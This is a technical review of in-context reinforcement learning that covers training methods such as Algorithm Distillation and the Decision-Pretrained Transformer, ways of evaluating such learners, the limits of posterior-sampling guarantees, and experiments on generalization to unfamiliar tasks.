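# Generalization limits and failure modes of in-context reinforcement learners

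## What is an in-context reinforcement learner, and when has it failed?

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) is improvement at a task that comes from the interaction history a model reads, with no change to the model's weights. An ordinary reinforcement learning program improves by updating its neural network's weights as it gains experience, whereas an in-context learner's weights are fixed before the test starts. During the test, the in-context learner reads a growing record of its observations, actions and rewards, and its choices get better as that record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this in-context improvement. According to the survey, the usual hypothesis is that the network carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm inside its forward pass, the single computation that turns an input into an output.

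Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, also require that the history contain evidence about the task and that the model act better because of it, rather than merely respond to a prompt. This requirement matters for much of what follows because a model can take in a long history without using it.

### Tasks, episodes and returns

A task here is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a problem in which actions have consequences. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

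$$\tau = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, H, \rho \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. $R$ gives a numerical reward, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states.

An episode is one pass of $H$ steps from a starting state, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. A policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ has the highest expected return. The smallest case is the multi-armed bandit, which has one state, one step per episode and several actions ("arms") with unknown average payoffs.

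An in-context learner trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution. With only one task, the network could store the right policy in its weights and never need the history. When tasks look alike but require different actions, the network can tell them apart only from the history. Held-out tasks are excluded from training but may still come from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution tasks are those the training distribution would rarely or never produce. A model can do well on held-out tasks and still fail on out-of-distribution ones.

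### Three ways to train one

The oldest method is online meta-RL, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network that has a memory. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network, which carries a vector called a hidden state from one step to the next. At each step, the network received the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. It played several episodes of the same task in a row, together called a trial, and kept its hidden state between episodes, resetting it only when a new task began. Training maximised the reward over the whole trial, so spending the first episode purely on exploration was worthwhile if later episodes made up for the lost reward.

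Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues published nearly the same design in the same month in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016). When they removed the reward from the network's input and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance on every bandit task.

The method works well on small problems. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² earned an average total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index (a near-optimal strategy designed by hand) and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore implement the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

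Algorithm Distillation (AD) replaces that search with imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning program, the source algorithm, separately on many tasks. They saved its learning histories, each running from clumsy first attempts to good play. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the source algorithm's next action at every point:

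$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $n$ indexes the learning histories and $t$ indexes the steps. The source algorithm observed $o_t$ and then took action $a_t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything earlier, including previous episodes. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the source algorithm's actions. Because the source algorithm improves over the history, a model that predicts it well predicts actions that are somewhat better than those in the context. In practice the model sees only part of the history at a time, and that part must span more than one episode for any improvement to be visible.

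A control experiment supports this reading. Laskin and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture and long context, but only on expert play. In three of their four exploration environments, its returns stayed flat or got worse. Experts do not search, so the model had no examples of search to imitate.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), from Lee and colleagues, imitates something else. Each training example contains a query state, a dataset $D$ of interactions with one task, and the action $a^\star$ that the optimal policy for that task would take in the query state. The model learns to predict that action:

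$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta\big(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\big)$$

$D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in the dataset, so the model has to respond to both small and large amounts of evidence. The interactions can come from random play and need not show any progress. The model learns to infer the task from them and respond as an expert on that task would.

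When $D$ is empty, several actions might be optimal, and the model spreads its probability over them. Sampling from this distribution makes the model explore, although it wasn't trained to. Under certain assumptions, this amounts to posterior sampling: drawing one task from current beliefs and acting optimally for it. Training requires optimal actions for the training tasks, but in a small gridworld, Lee and colleagues got comparable results with actions from an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning.

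Large language models can show the same behaviour. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put a model's earlier answers and their numerical rewards back into its prompt, and the answers improved over the rounds. Performance dropped when they left the rewards out. However, *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that flipping, randomising or removing the rewards barely changed the improvement curve.

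### One run in Darkroom

Darkroom is a gridworld small enough to follow by hand. In the version Laskin and colleagues used, the room is a 9-by-9 grid and the goal is one of its 81 cells. Each episode lasts 20 steps and starts with the agent in the centre. At every step the agent moves left, right, up or down, or stays put. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal and 0 otherwise.

The agent observes only its own coordinates, which don't reveal the goal. This is deliberate, because a model could solve the task without trial and error if an observation revealed it. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) splits the 81 goals nine to one into training and test goals, so the test goals are at locations absent from training. The rules vary between papers. Lee and colleagues used a 10-by-10 room and 100-step episodes,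 so their returns are not comparable with the others.

Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is three cells to the right of the centre and two cells up. Under the rules, it is five moves away.

In episode 1, the history is empty and the agent wanders. On step 17 it reaches the goal by chance and receives its first reward. A working learner stays there for the remaining steps, and the return is 4.

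In **episode 2**, the agent starts in the centre again, but the history now contains the coordinates where it received the reward. It heads towards them, makes a small detour, arrives on step 7 and stays. The return is 14.

**Episode 10.** It takes the shortest path, arrives on step 5 and stays. The return is 16, the maximum for this goal.

A less lucky first episode would have returned 0, but that would not count as failure. Twenty steps can reach at most 20 of the 80 cells outside the centre, so even a perfect search needs at least four episodes to cover the room. The test would then be whether the learner tries new cells in episode 2, since the zero rewards show where the goal is not. Learners also differ in how quickly they find the goal. Laskin and colleagues ran their Darkroom tests for 1,000 episodes, and in the 10-by-10 version DPT solved held-out goals faster than AD on average.

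Suppose a broken learner stops when it finds the goal but carries nothing over to the next episode, and follows the same route through 20 cells every time. Averaged over all 81 goals, it would earn about 2.6 per episode, while an agent given the goal's location would earn about 16.5. Its average would be the same in episode 10 as in episode 1.

### Telling learning from a good score

The basic way to evaluate an in-context reinforcement learner is with a return curve, which plots return against episode number, usually averaged over many tasks. A flat curve is the clearest sign of failure. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret the flat curves of AD and DPT in a cooperative cooking game as a sign of failure.

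A curve can also start high and stay there. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT-style model on 209 tasks from ten domains. In four of the domains, it performed almost as well in the first episode as the demonstrator, the expert whose actions it had learned from. This is fine on training tasks, where it means that the weights already hold a good policy and the model has little more to learn from the history. On an unfamiliar task, a curve that stayed flat well below the best possible performance would be a failure to learn.

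Another failure is improvement that stops early. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gives an example from language models. On unseen maze and code-breaking games, a model trained on isolated episodes began somewhat ahead of the untrained model, then levelled off or got worse. A model trained across episodes kept improving.

An average doesn't show any of these shapes. The Darkroom run above averages 14.6 over ten episodes if the learner reaches 16 by the third. A model that scored 15 every time would have a higher average without improving. Constant scores like these can come from a policy stored in the weights, an observation that reveals the task, or an easy task. In one kitchen of the cooking game, AD averaged 40 with a very capable partner, and random actions averaged 38.8.

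Adaptation gain measures the change directly. For a run of $K$ episodes with returns $G_1, \dots, G_K$, it is the mean of the last $m$ returns minus the mean of the first $m$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=K-m+1}^{K} G_k \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} G_k$$

Jing and colleagues set $m$ to 20 in runs of 100 episodes. If the Darkroom run continues at 16 for 100 episodes, its adaptation gain is 12 with $m = 1$ but only 0.7 with $m = 20$, because nearly all of the learning happens within the first 20-episode window. A small gain can therefore mean either no learning or very fast learning, and the full curve is needed to tell which.

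Even a rising curve does not quite prove that the history caused the rise, but altering the history tests this directly. *VLRLA* (2026) reports such a test on a robot-control model. With the history blanked out, success stayed near zero. With the first episode's history repeated in place of new experience, success rose once and then stayed flat, as expected if the gains come from new evidence in the context.

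Returns also mean different things on different tasks. In Darkroom the best possible return is 20 for a goal next to the centre and 13 for a goal in a corner. Researchers who average over many tasks therefore rescale each return to a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{demonstrator return} - \text{random return}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, or 100%. The scale depends on the demonstrator, so a better demonstrator lowers the score of an unchanged model. The score measures only the level of performance, so a model can reach 100% without improving during the test.

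The last thing to check is what the context held at the start. In a cold start it is empty, and the model has to gather its own evidence. In prompted evaluation the experimenters fill it with demonstrations beforehand. Polubarov and colleagues report a normalised score of 102% on unseen driving tasks, but with a fixed prompt of up to 2,500 steps of expert play. This is a strong result, but a model can reach that score by copying the expert, so the score doesn't show whether the model could have found the policy alone.

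A prompt can still be informative if the run continues after the prompt ends. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with play of varying quality from the source algorithm. The model trained on expert play stayed at roughly the level of the play it was given, while AD kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

The failures in the table can all hide behind a respectable average.

| Failure | Symptom |
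|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | Returns rise on tasks like the training tasks and stay low on tasks of a new kind |
| Too few or too similar training tasks | Good play on training tasks, little or no improvement on held-out ones |
| Fixed policy | The model acts the same way whatever its history contains |
| Stalled exploration | The agent never meets a reward, and returns stay at or near zero |
| Outgrown context window | Improvement stops or reverses once early episodes drop out of the input |
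| Task change partway through | Returns fall after the change and recover slowly or never |
| Misleading history | Play gets worse when another policy collected the history or its rewards are false |
| Self-conditioning | The error rate climbs as the model's own errors pile up in the context |

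## What does pretraining guarantee, and where does the guarantee end?

Both AD and DPT train a model by minimising a loss over recorded data, and we can work out exactly what a model at the minimum would output. This shows why such a model can learn from its history, and for which histories and tasks there is any reason to expect learning.

### What the AD loss teaches

Before action $a_t$, an AD model reads the history $h_{t-1}$ and the current observation $o_t$, together written $x_t$. Suppose the experimenters produce each training history by drawing a task $\tau$ with prior probability $p(\tau)$ and running the source algorithm on it. Ma and colleagues derive the best possible model from this set-up.

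Averaging over tasks gives the probability that a history turns up anywhere in the training data:

$$P(x_t) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\, P(x_t \mid \tau)$$

With enough training histories, the AD loss (per history) approaches

$$\sum_{t} \sum_{x_t} P(x_t) \Big[ -\sum_{a} P(a \mid x_t) \log P_\theta(a \mid x_t) \Big]$$

The bracket is a cross-entropy, and it is smallest when the model's probabilities $P_\theta(a \mid x_t)$ equal the true ones, $P(a \mid x_t)$. A flexible enough network can achieve this for every history at once. Splitting the true probabilities up by task then gives

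$$P_{\theta^\star}(a \mid x_t) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x_t)\, P(a \mid x_t, \tau), \qquad P(\tau \mid x_t) = \frac{p(\tau)\, P(x_t \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\, P(x_t \mid \tau')}$$

$P(\tau \mid x_t)$ is the posterior probability that the task is $\tau$ given the history $x_t$. $P(a \mid x_t, \tau)$ is the probability that the source algorithm takes action $a$ after that history on that task.

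In the loss, $P(x_t)$ multiplies the bracket, so a history that no training task can produce has zero weight, and the loss is the same whatever the model outputs there. The formula therefore holds only for histories that the training data can produce.

### When the model has to infer something

Ma and colleagues interpret the formula as a model that first infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would on it, but the inference step is often unnecessary. An ordinary source algorithm chooses its actions from its own history alone, without access to the task's identity. $P(a \mid x_t, \tau)$ is therefore the same for every task, so it factors out of the sum, and the remaining task probabilities add up to 1. A model that reads everything the source algorithm read only has to copy it. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) reaches the same conclusion and adds that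 if the source algorithm performs badly, so will the model, regardless of how many trajectories it trains on.

The model has to infer missing history when its context contains less of that history than the source algorithm used. Suppose a bandit algorithm tries arm 1 twenty times, gets low rewards and drops it. If the model's window covers only recent pulls, it contains no pulls of arm 1. To predict the next action, the model has to infer from the remaining pulls what the missing ones probably showed.

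Inference is also necessary when the training labels contain knowledge that the history lacks, as DPT's optimal actions do. For a dataset $D$ and a state $s$, the best DPT model outputs

$$\sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi^\star_\tau$ is the optimal policy for task $\tau$, and the sum is exactly the probability that posterior sampling would choose $a$.

Lin and colleagues treat AD and DPT as two cases of one rule, in which the model learns to imitate the algorithm that supplies the action labels, averaged over a probability distribution for whatever the model can't observe. They also cover the case where the optimal action is unknown and the experimenters estimate it from the complete trajectory, including later steps. The guarantee then also requires the distribution of those estimates to be close to the posterior distribution over optimal actions.

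### The DPT guarantee and its conditions

Lee and colleagues prove that, given the same dataset, a DPT model and a posterior sampler produce the same distribution of states and actions over an episode. The theorem rests on four conditions:

- **Exact fit.** For every input, the model's output equals the true conditional probability in the training distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this by the limit of unlimited training data.
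- **Coverage.** Training gives positive probability to every input that matters, so those conditional probabilities exist.
- **Uninformed data collection.** Whatever policy collected the contexts chose its actions from what it had observed, without knowing the task. Random play and ordinary reinforcement learning both qualify. Expert demonstrations do not, because an expert's choices give away the answer.
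- **An extra input.** The model also reads the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there.

The extra input matters because a posterior sampler draws one task at the start of an episode and keeps it throughout. Standard DPT samples each action separately, conditioned on the same dataset. If that dataset is consistent with both a goal on the left and a goal on the right, the model can step left, then right, then left again. A model that also takes its own earlier moves as input can keep heading towards the same goal. Bandit episodes last one step, so the problem doesn't arise there, but in longer episodes standard DPT only approximates posterior sampling.

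Behaving like a posterior sampler is useful because posterior sampling has bounded regret, the total reward lost relative to the optimal policy. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and expected rewards between 0 and 1, Lee and colleagues bound the expected regret over $K$ episodes by

$$\tilde{O}\big(C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}\big)$$

The tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. $C$ is an upper limit on how much more probable any task is in testing than in training. If one task is ten times as common in testing, $C$ is at least 10. If a test task never occurs in training, no finite $C$ exists, so there is no bound.

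*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the model's beliefs as concentrating on the true test task as the context grows. This holds only if training gave that task some probability and the context contains enough information to distinguish it from other tasks.

### How far a real model can fall short

No finite network trained on finite data fits exactly. Lin and colleagues replace exact fit with a limit on the error. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

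$$\big| G_{\text{model}} - G_{\text{target}} \big| \;\le\; c\, T^2 \sqrt{\kappa}\, \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log (V T/\delta)}{N}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right)$$

$G$ is the expected total reward over $T$ steps. The target is the algorithm the model should learn to imitate, which is the source algorithm for AD and Thompson sampling for DPT. $N$ is the number of training trajectories, and $c$ is a constant. $V$ is the number of noticeably different algorithms the network could represent, so it rises with network size. $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best possible weights are from reproducing the target.

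The proof assumes that the trajectories are independent, that training finds the weights with the highest likelihood, and that the test tasks come from the training distribution. Lin and colleagues state the last assumption explicitly. In early experiments, their models did badly when the reward distribution shifted or the run got longer.

$\kappa$ measures how far the algorithm that collected the contexts differs from the target:

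$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}} \left[ \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid x_t)}{P_{\text{collector}}(a_t \mid x_t)} \right]$$

In AD, the source algorithm is both collector and target, so $\kappa = 1$. In DPT, $\kappa$ can be very large. For example, if the target always picks one particular arm out of five while the collector picks uniformly at random, each step multiplies $\kappa$ by 5, and after ten steps it is about 9.8 million. The model would then have to act on histories that almost never appeared in its training data.

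Lin and colleagues suggest mixing in trajectories from the target. If a tenth of the training trajectories come from Thompson sampling, $\kappa$ can't exceed 10. They tested this on five-arm bandits with shares of 0, 10, 50 and 100%, and a larger $\kappa$ came with more regret relative to Thompson sampling. But the model trained on purely random contexts kept up with Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls, which is better than the bound predicts.

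The bound is very loose, so it is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size. Their bandit runs lasted 200 steps with payoffs of 0 or 1, so the total reward can't exceed 200. Leaving $c$ aside, the bound is uninformative until $N$ exceeds 40,000 times $\log(VT/\delta)$. By their formula, that logarithm is above 250,000 for the eight-layer network they trained, again up to a constant, so $N$ would have to exceed roughly ten billion trajectories. They used 100,000, and the AD model's regret on five-arm bandits was still indistinguishable from its source algorithm's.

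Lin and colleagues also prove that some setting of a transformer's weights implements each of several standard algorithms, including Thompson sampling for linear bandits. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, object that this construction is overly complicated and that there is no evidence training would produce it.

Their own theorem shows that, at one minimum of the training loss, a model trained by reinforcement learning carries out temporal difference learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward a policy will earn. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models that write out intermediate steps, and proves that the error falls geometrically with the number of steps, down to a floor set by the length of the context. Both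 results apply to simplified transformers that predict the value of a fixed policy, so neither covers how a model chooses actions.

### A goal with zero prior probability

A small example shows what happens where these guarantees end. One of three cells, A, B or C, is the goal, and the agent visits one cell per step. The goal gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and each of the other cells does so with probability 0.2. The goal was A or B with equal probability in training, but it is C in the test.

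Suppose the context holds twenty visits: five to A with one reward, five to B with one reward, and ten to C with eight rewards. This record is $4^9 = 262{,}144$ times as probable if the goal is C as if it is A or B. The table shows the beliefs that result from multiplying each goal's prior by its likelihood and rescaling. It also shows the beliefs of a model whose training included C once in a thousand tasks.

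| Goal | Relative likelihood | Prior without C | Belief after 20 visits | Prior with a little C | Belief after 20 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.002 |
| C | 262,144 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.996 |

Zero times any likelihood is zero, so even a million more visits would not change the belief in C. A posterior sampler with this prior visits A or B on every step, because either A or B is optimal in each task it considers possible. It earns 0.2 per step on average instead of 0.8, so its regret grows linearly with the number of steps, and it never collects its own evidence about C.

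Without noise, the goal always gives a reward and the other cells never do. The agent visits A, gets no reward and concludes that the goal is B. It then visits B and gets no reward there either. No training task can produce this history, so every term in the posterior is zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

A real network still outputs some action at this point. The action depends on how the network extrapolates from its training histories, and the theorem doesn't cover that. The network might go back to A, stay at B or try somewhere new.

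Extrapolation can also help. Lee and colleagues trained DPT on 80 of Darkroom's 100 goals, and the model went on to find the other 20. A strict posterior over the 80 training goals would give those 20 zero probability, so the equivalence with posterior sampling doesn't explain the success, which comes from how the network generalises.

A prior can also do harm without assigning zero probability to anything. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) measures the gap between two distributions by their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It constructs pairs of priors for which Thompson sampling's behaviour over $n$ pulls differs by at least $n/2$ times the distance between the priors. If two such priors are 0.01 apart, the resulting distributions over runs are at least 0.1 apart after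 20 pulls. This is a worst case, but it shows that evidence does not always correct a small error in the prior.

### Do trained models behave like posterior samplers?

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, test this in bandits, where standard DPT needs no extra input to match the theory. They define a posterior sampler broadly, as any model whose choices could be explained by some prior combined with some fixed rule for turning a task into an action. They prove that every such model meets two conditions.

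One is sufficient-statistic invariance. In a bandit with Gaussian rewards of known variance, or with rewards of 0 or 1, the posterior depends only on how often each arm was pulled and its total reward. Two contexts with the same counts and totals must therefore lead to the same action probabilities. Chen and colleagues altered contexts while preserving these numbers, either by sorting the pulls from lowest reward to highest or by replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus noise that sums to zero.

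The other is the martingale property, which requires the average of future beliefs to equal the current belief. If a model extends its history with its own predicted actions and rewards, its action probabilities may change in any single continuation, but their average across many continuations must equal the starting probabilities.

Standard DPT doesn't predict rewards, so it can't generate continuations. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward, and GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling.

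The tests used five-arm Gaussian and Bernoulli (0-or-1) bandits and ten-arm linear bandits, in which the arms' average payoffs all depend on the same two unknown numbers. Each invariance test covered 5,000 environments, each with its own context. Each martingale test used 5,000 continuations of a single starting context. The significance level was 5%.

All three models failed every invariance test. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two, both on Bernoulli bandits with contexts the model had collected itself (p = 0.099 and 0.094). Sensitivity to order was not the main cause. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the pulls could not affect the output, both models still failed the reward-replacement tests, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

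On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed Thompson sampling's, so poor decisions did not explain the failures either. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that a model maintains and updates a posterior as Thompson sampling does.

Whether a model should pass the invariance tests depends on what it assumes about rewards. If it allows for payoffs that drift over time, the order of the pulls is informative. If it treats the noise level as unknown, the spread of the rewards is informative too, and the replacement noise was nearly twice as spread out as the real noise (a standard deviation of 0.58 against 0.3). A Bayesian model with either assumption would fail despite correct inference. Chen and colleagues state the condition for DPT and argue that their two variants meet it by design. The altered contexts are also very unusual. Random play would produce 50 Gaussian rewards in ascending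 order about once in $10^{64}$ attempts, so a model can't learn much about such histories from a finite training set.

The martingale property doesn't require a particular reward model, but even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the martingale test. It learns to predict the reward of the best arm, which tends to be higher than the reward from an ordinary pull of the same arm. Suppose arm 1 is known to pay half the time, while arm 2 is equally likely to pay 90% or 10% of the time. An ideal DPT′ gives arm 2 a probability of 0.5 of being best, but whenever it generates a pull of arm 2, it draws the reward as if that arm paid 90% of the time. After one generated pull of either arm, the probability it gives arm 2 averages 0.66 instead of 0.5. GDPT learns from ordinary pulls and doesn't have this flaw, so its failures are more informative.

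The p-values, many of them below $10^{-300}$, are a poor guide to the size of the violations, because with 5,000 samples the test detects very small average shifts. The test statistic equals 5,000 times $d^2$, where $d$ is the average shift in action probabilities divided by its variability across samples, taking all arms together. DPT's weakest rejection (p = 0.0002, on linear bandits) corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.08, which is small. A p-value of $3 \times 10^{-112}$ on Gaussian bandits corresponds to about 0.3, and one below $10^{-300}$ to at least 0.5.

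Even a $d$ of 0.5 could reflect changes of a fraction of a percentage point in the action probabilities, if those changes are consistent enough. Chen and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between each model's action probabilities and Thompson sampling's. On Gaussian bandits with contexts supplied in advance, the distance stayed above zero for DPT′ and GDPT even though their choices were about as good as Thompson sampling's. This confirms that the models behave differently from Thompson sampling, but it doesn't measure how much sorting or replacing the rewards changes their action probabilities.

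## Can the model learn tasks unlike those it was trained on?

The guarantees for AD and DPT do not extend beyond the training distribution, so only experiments can show how a model behaves there. In experiments so far, models have usually handled a new goal or slightly different physics, but have usually failed when the task required a new kind of behaviour.

This pattern is easy to miss because papers use "unseen" for tasks as different as a familiar room with the goal in another cell and a video game with different rules. The table lists the kinds of novelty in rough order of difficulty.

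| What is new | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Layout, physics and form of the reward | Darkroom with the goal in a cell absent from training |
| Physical parameters or operating conditions | The machine and its objective | A walking robot under 10% stronger gravity |
| Reward rule | The actions and their effects | A bandit in which different arms tend to pay |
| Task family | The format of observations and actions | A robot arm that learned to open drawers has to pick objects out of a bin |
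| Observations or actions | Possibly nothing | A bandit with more arms, or a robot with different joints |

The size of a change matters as well as its type, so a large change in gravity could be harder for the model to adapt to than a small change in the reward.

### New goals in a familiar setting

The earliest evidence concerns new goals. Besides Darkroom, Laskin and colleagues tested AD on Key-to-Door, where the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in the same 9-by-9 room. The key and door can each be in any of 81 cells, which makes 6,561 possible tasks, and AD trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. It still played almost optimally on the test tasks, most of which were new. In Watermaze, a 3D maze that the agent sees as pixels, the hidden platform can be anywhere, so practically every test goal is new. AD's final return there was within 13% of RL²'s.

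Laskin and colleagues call the Key-to-Door result in-distribution generalization. A held-out goal is new to the model, but it usually lies among training goals. If Lee and colleagues chose DPT's 20 held-out Darkroom goals at random, then on average between six and seven of the eight cells around a held-out goal away from the walls are training goals. A network that treats nearby coordinates alike would need little extrapolation to handle such a goal.

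Robot manipulation is a harder test of the same ability. Polubarov and colleagues trained Vintix II, their large DPT-style model, on 45 of the 50 simulated robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World benchmark. On those 45 tasks, with goal positions not seen in training, it reached a normalised score of 85% from a cold start. REGENT, a model that retrieves stored demonstrations, scored 3 points lower with 100 expert episodes per task.

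The average includes nine tasks, out of 45, on which Vintix II scored 20% or less from a cold start. With expert demonstrations in its context, it matched the demonstrator on all nine. The network could therefore perform these tasks, but it didn't learn to do so without demonstrations.

### Changed physics and operating conditions

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) extended AD from gridworlds to simulated machines. Its model, the predecessor of Vintix II, has 300 million parameters and a context of 8,192 steps. It was trained on 87 tasks in four domains: MuJoCo (mostly walking and balancing robots), Meta-World, Bi-DexHands (a pair of robot hands) and Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant control).

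Recording a reinforcement learning program's progress on every task is expensive, so they imitated a learning history by adding noise to an expert:

$$a_t = (1-\epsilon_t)\,\pi_D(s_t) + \epsilon_t u_t$$

$\pi_D$ is the demonstrator's policy and $u_t$ is a random action. The noise level $\epsilon_t$ falls from 1 to 0 over the record, so play improves from random to the demonstrator's level without any learning.

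The MuJoCo tests of Vintix raised the viscosity from 0 to 0.05 or 0.1 and changed gravity by 10% in either direction. The observations didn't reveal these changes. In Industrial-Benchmark, a parameter called the setpoint alters the dynamics. Training covered setpoints from 0 to 75, and the tests used 80 to 100. From a cold start, Vintix approached the demonstrator's performance in both domains, though it needed more episodes than usual in MuJoCo and its final performance was slightly lower in Industrial-Benchmark.

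The rising curves are evidence of adaptation, but the model had little to work out. Vintix and Vintix II use a separate small network, called an encoder, for each format of observations and actions. Seven of the 11 MuJoCo machines have a format that no other MuJoCo task shares. For these, the choice of encoder already identifies the machine, so the model only has to infer the altered physics from the history.

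Vintix II later matched the demonstrator on 10 of the 11 MuJoCo tasks with altered physics, again from a cold start. It scored 80% on the other, a pendulum-balancing task. The demonstrator earned only 222 on that task, compared with 1,000 under normal physics, so the model's 80% corresponds to a return of about 180. Matching the demonstrator under changed physics therefore doesn't necessarily mean performing well.

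### A new reward rule

Laskin and colleagues tested models on bandit tasks with 10 arms and 100 pulls, changing which arms tended to give rewards after training. These were the odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training tasks and the even-numbered arms in 95% of the test tasks. AD performed nearly as well as its source algorithm, UCB, which picks the arm with the highest plausible reward. RL² and a model trained only on expert play did worse.

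A likely explanation is that UCB treats all arms alike. A model that copies UCB's response to a history doesn't need to learn that odd arms are usually better. RL², by contrast, maximises reward on the training tasks, where favouring odd arms usually yields more reward.

The shift is also milder than it sounds because even-numbered arms were already the better ones in about one training task in twenty. Such tasks are 19 times as common in the test, so the regret bound for posterior sampling would still exist, but it would be loose, with a constant $C$ of 19.

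Lee and colleagues trained DPT on five-arm bandits whose rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3, then tested it at other noise levels on 200 bandits for 500 pulls each. They report that DPT handles the unfamiliar noise levels. The best arm is still the one with the highest average reward, so the new noise level changes only how much evidence the model needs to identify it.

A changed reward is much harder to handle when it requires new movements. HumEnv is a simulated humanoid whose body and physics stay the same while the reward function changes. Vintix II trained on 12 of its poses and movements, such as crawling and crouching. On three held-out tasks (a T-pose, a rotation and a split), it scored 20%, 10% and 0% from a cold start, and expert demonstrations barely changed the scores. It averaged only about 47% on the training tasks, so part of the problem is that it never learned to control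 the body well. The rotation task appears under the same name in the training list, which may be a labelling mistake.

### New task families, with demonstrations

In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) tested transfer to new games. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks. In each, they trained a model on expert play from 12 tasks and tested it on four others. One Procgen training game involves eating smaller fish, while a test game involves jumping between ledges and avoiding bombs. The two share only their set of actions.

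Before each test, the experimenters gave the model up to seven expert demonstrations of the same level in its context. The model therefore had to imitate an expert in an unfamiliar game, which is easier than discovering how to play it.

Even imitation depended on the form of the training data. In a pilot experiment, Raparthy and colleagues trained two models on one MiniHack task and tested them on another, with one demonstration each. The model trained on sequences of several episodes had an average return of 0.78, while the model trained on single episodes averaged −0.32 because it had never had to use one episode as a guide to the next.

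To check for simple copying, Raparthy and colleagues built a lookup table that repeats the expert's action whenever exactly the same state recurs. The games sometimes repeat the player's previous action at random, so the agent drifts into states that aren't in the table. On MiniHack, the model beat the table, and its returns rose with more demonstrations. The Procgen evidence is weaker because they describe the model as only competitive with the table on one of the four games, Plunder, so copying may account for much of its success there.

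They attribute the difficulty of such transfer to the fact that a wrong move or bad luck in a game can put the agent in a state that no demonstration covers, and sometimes it can't recover. More demonstrations cover more states, which would explain why they help.

### New task families from a cold start

Polubarov and colleagues tested whether Vintix could learn new task families without demonstrations. They used the five Meta-World tasks outside the 45 training tasks (a standard split called ML45) and held-out Bi-DexHands tasks, and concluded that Vintix could not yet handle significantly new tasks. It scored 47% on unlocking a door with the robot arm and stayed at 31% throughout on opening a door inward with the robot hands. It did no better than random play at picking objects from a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. The researchers suspected that 87 training tasks were too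 few.

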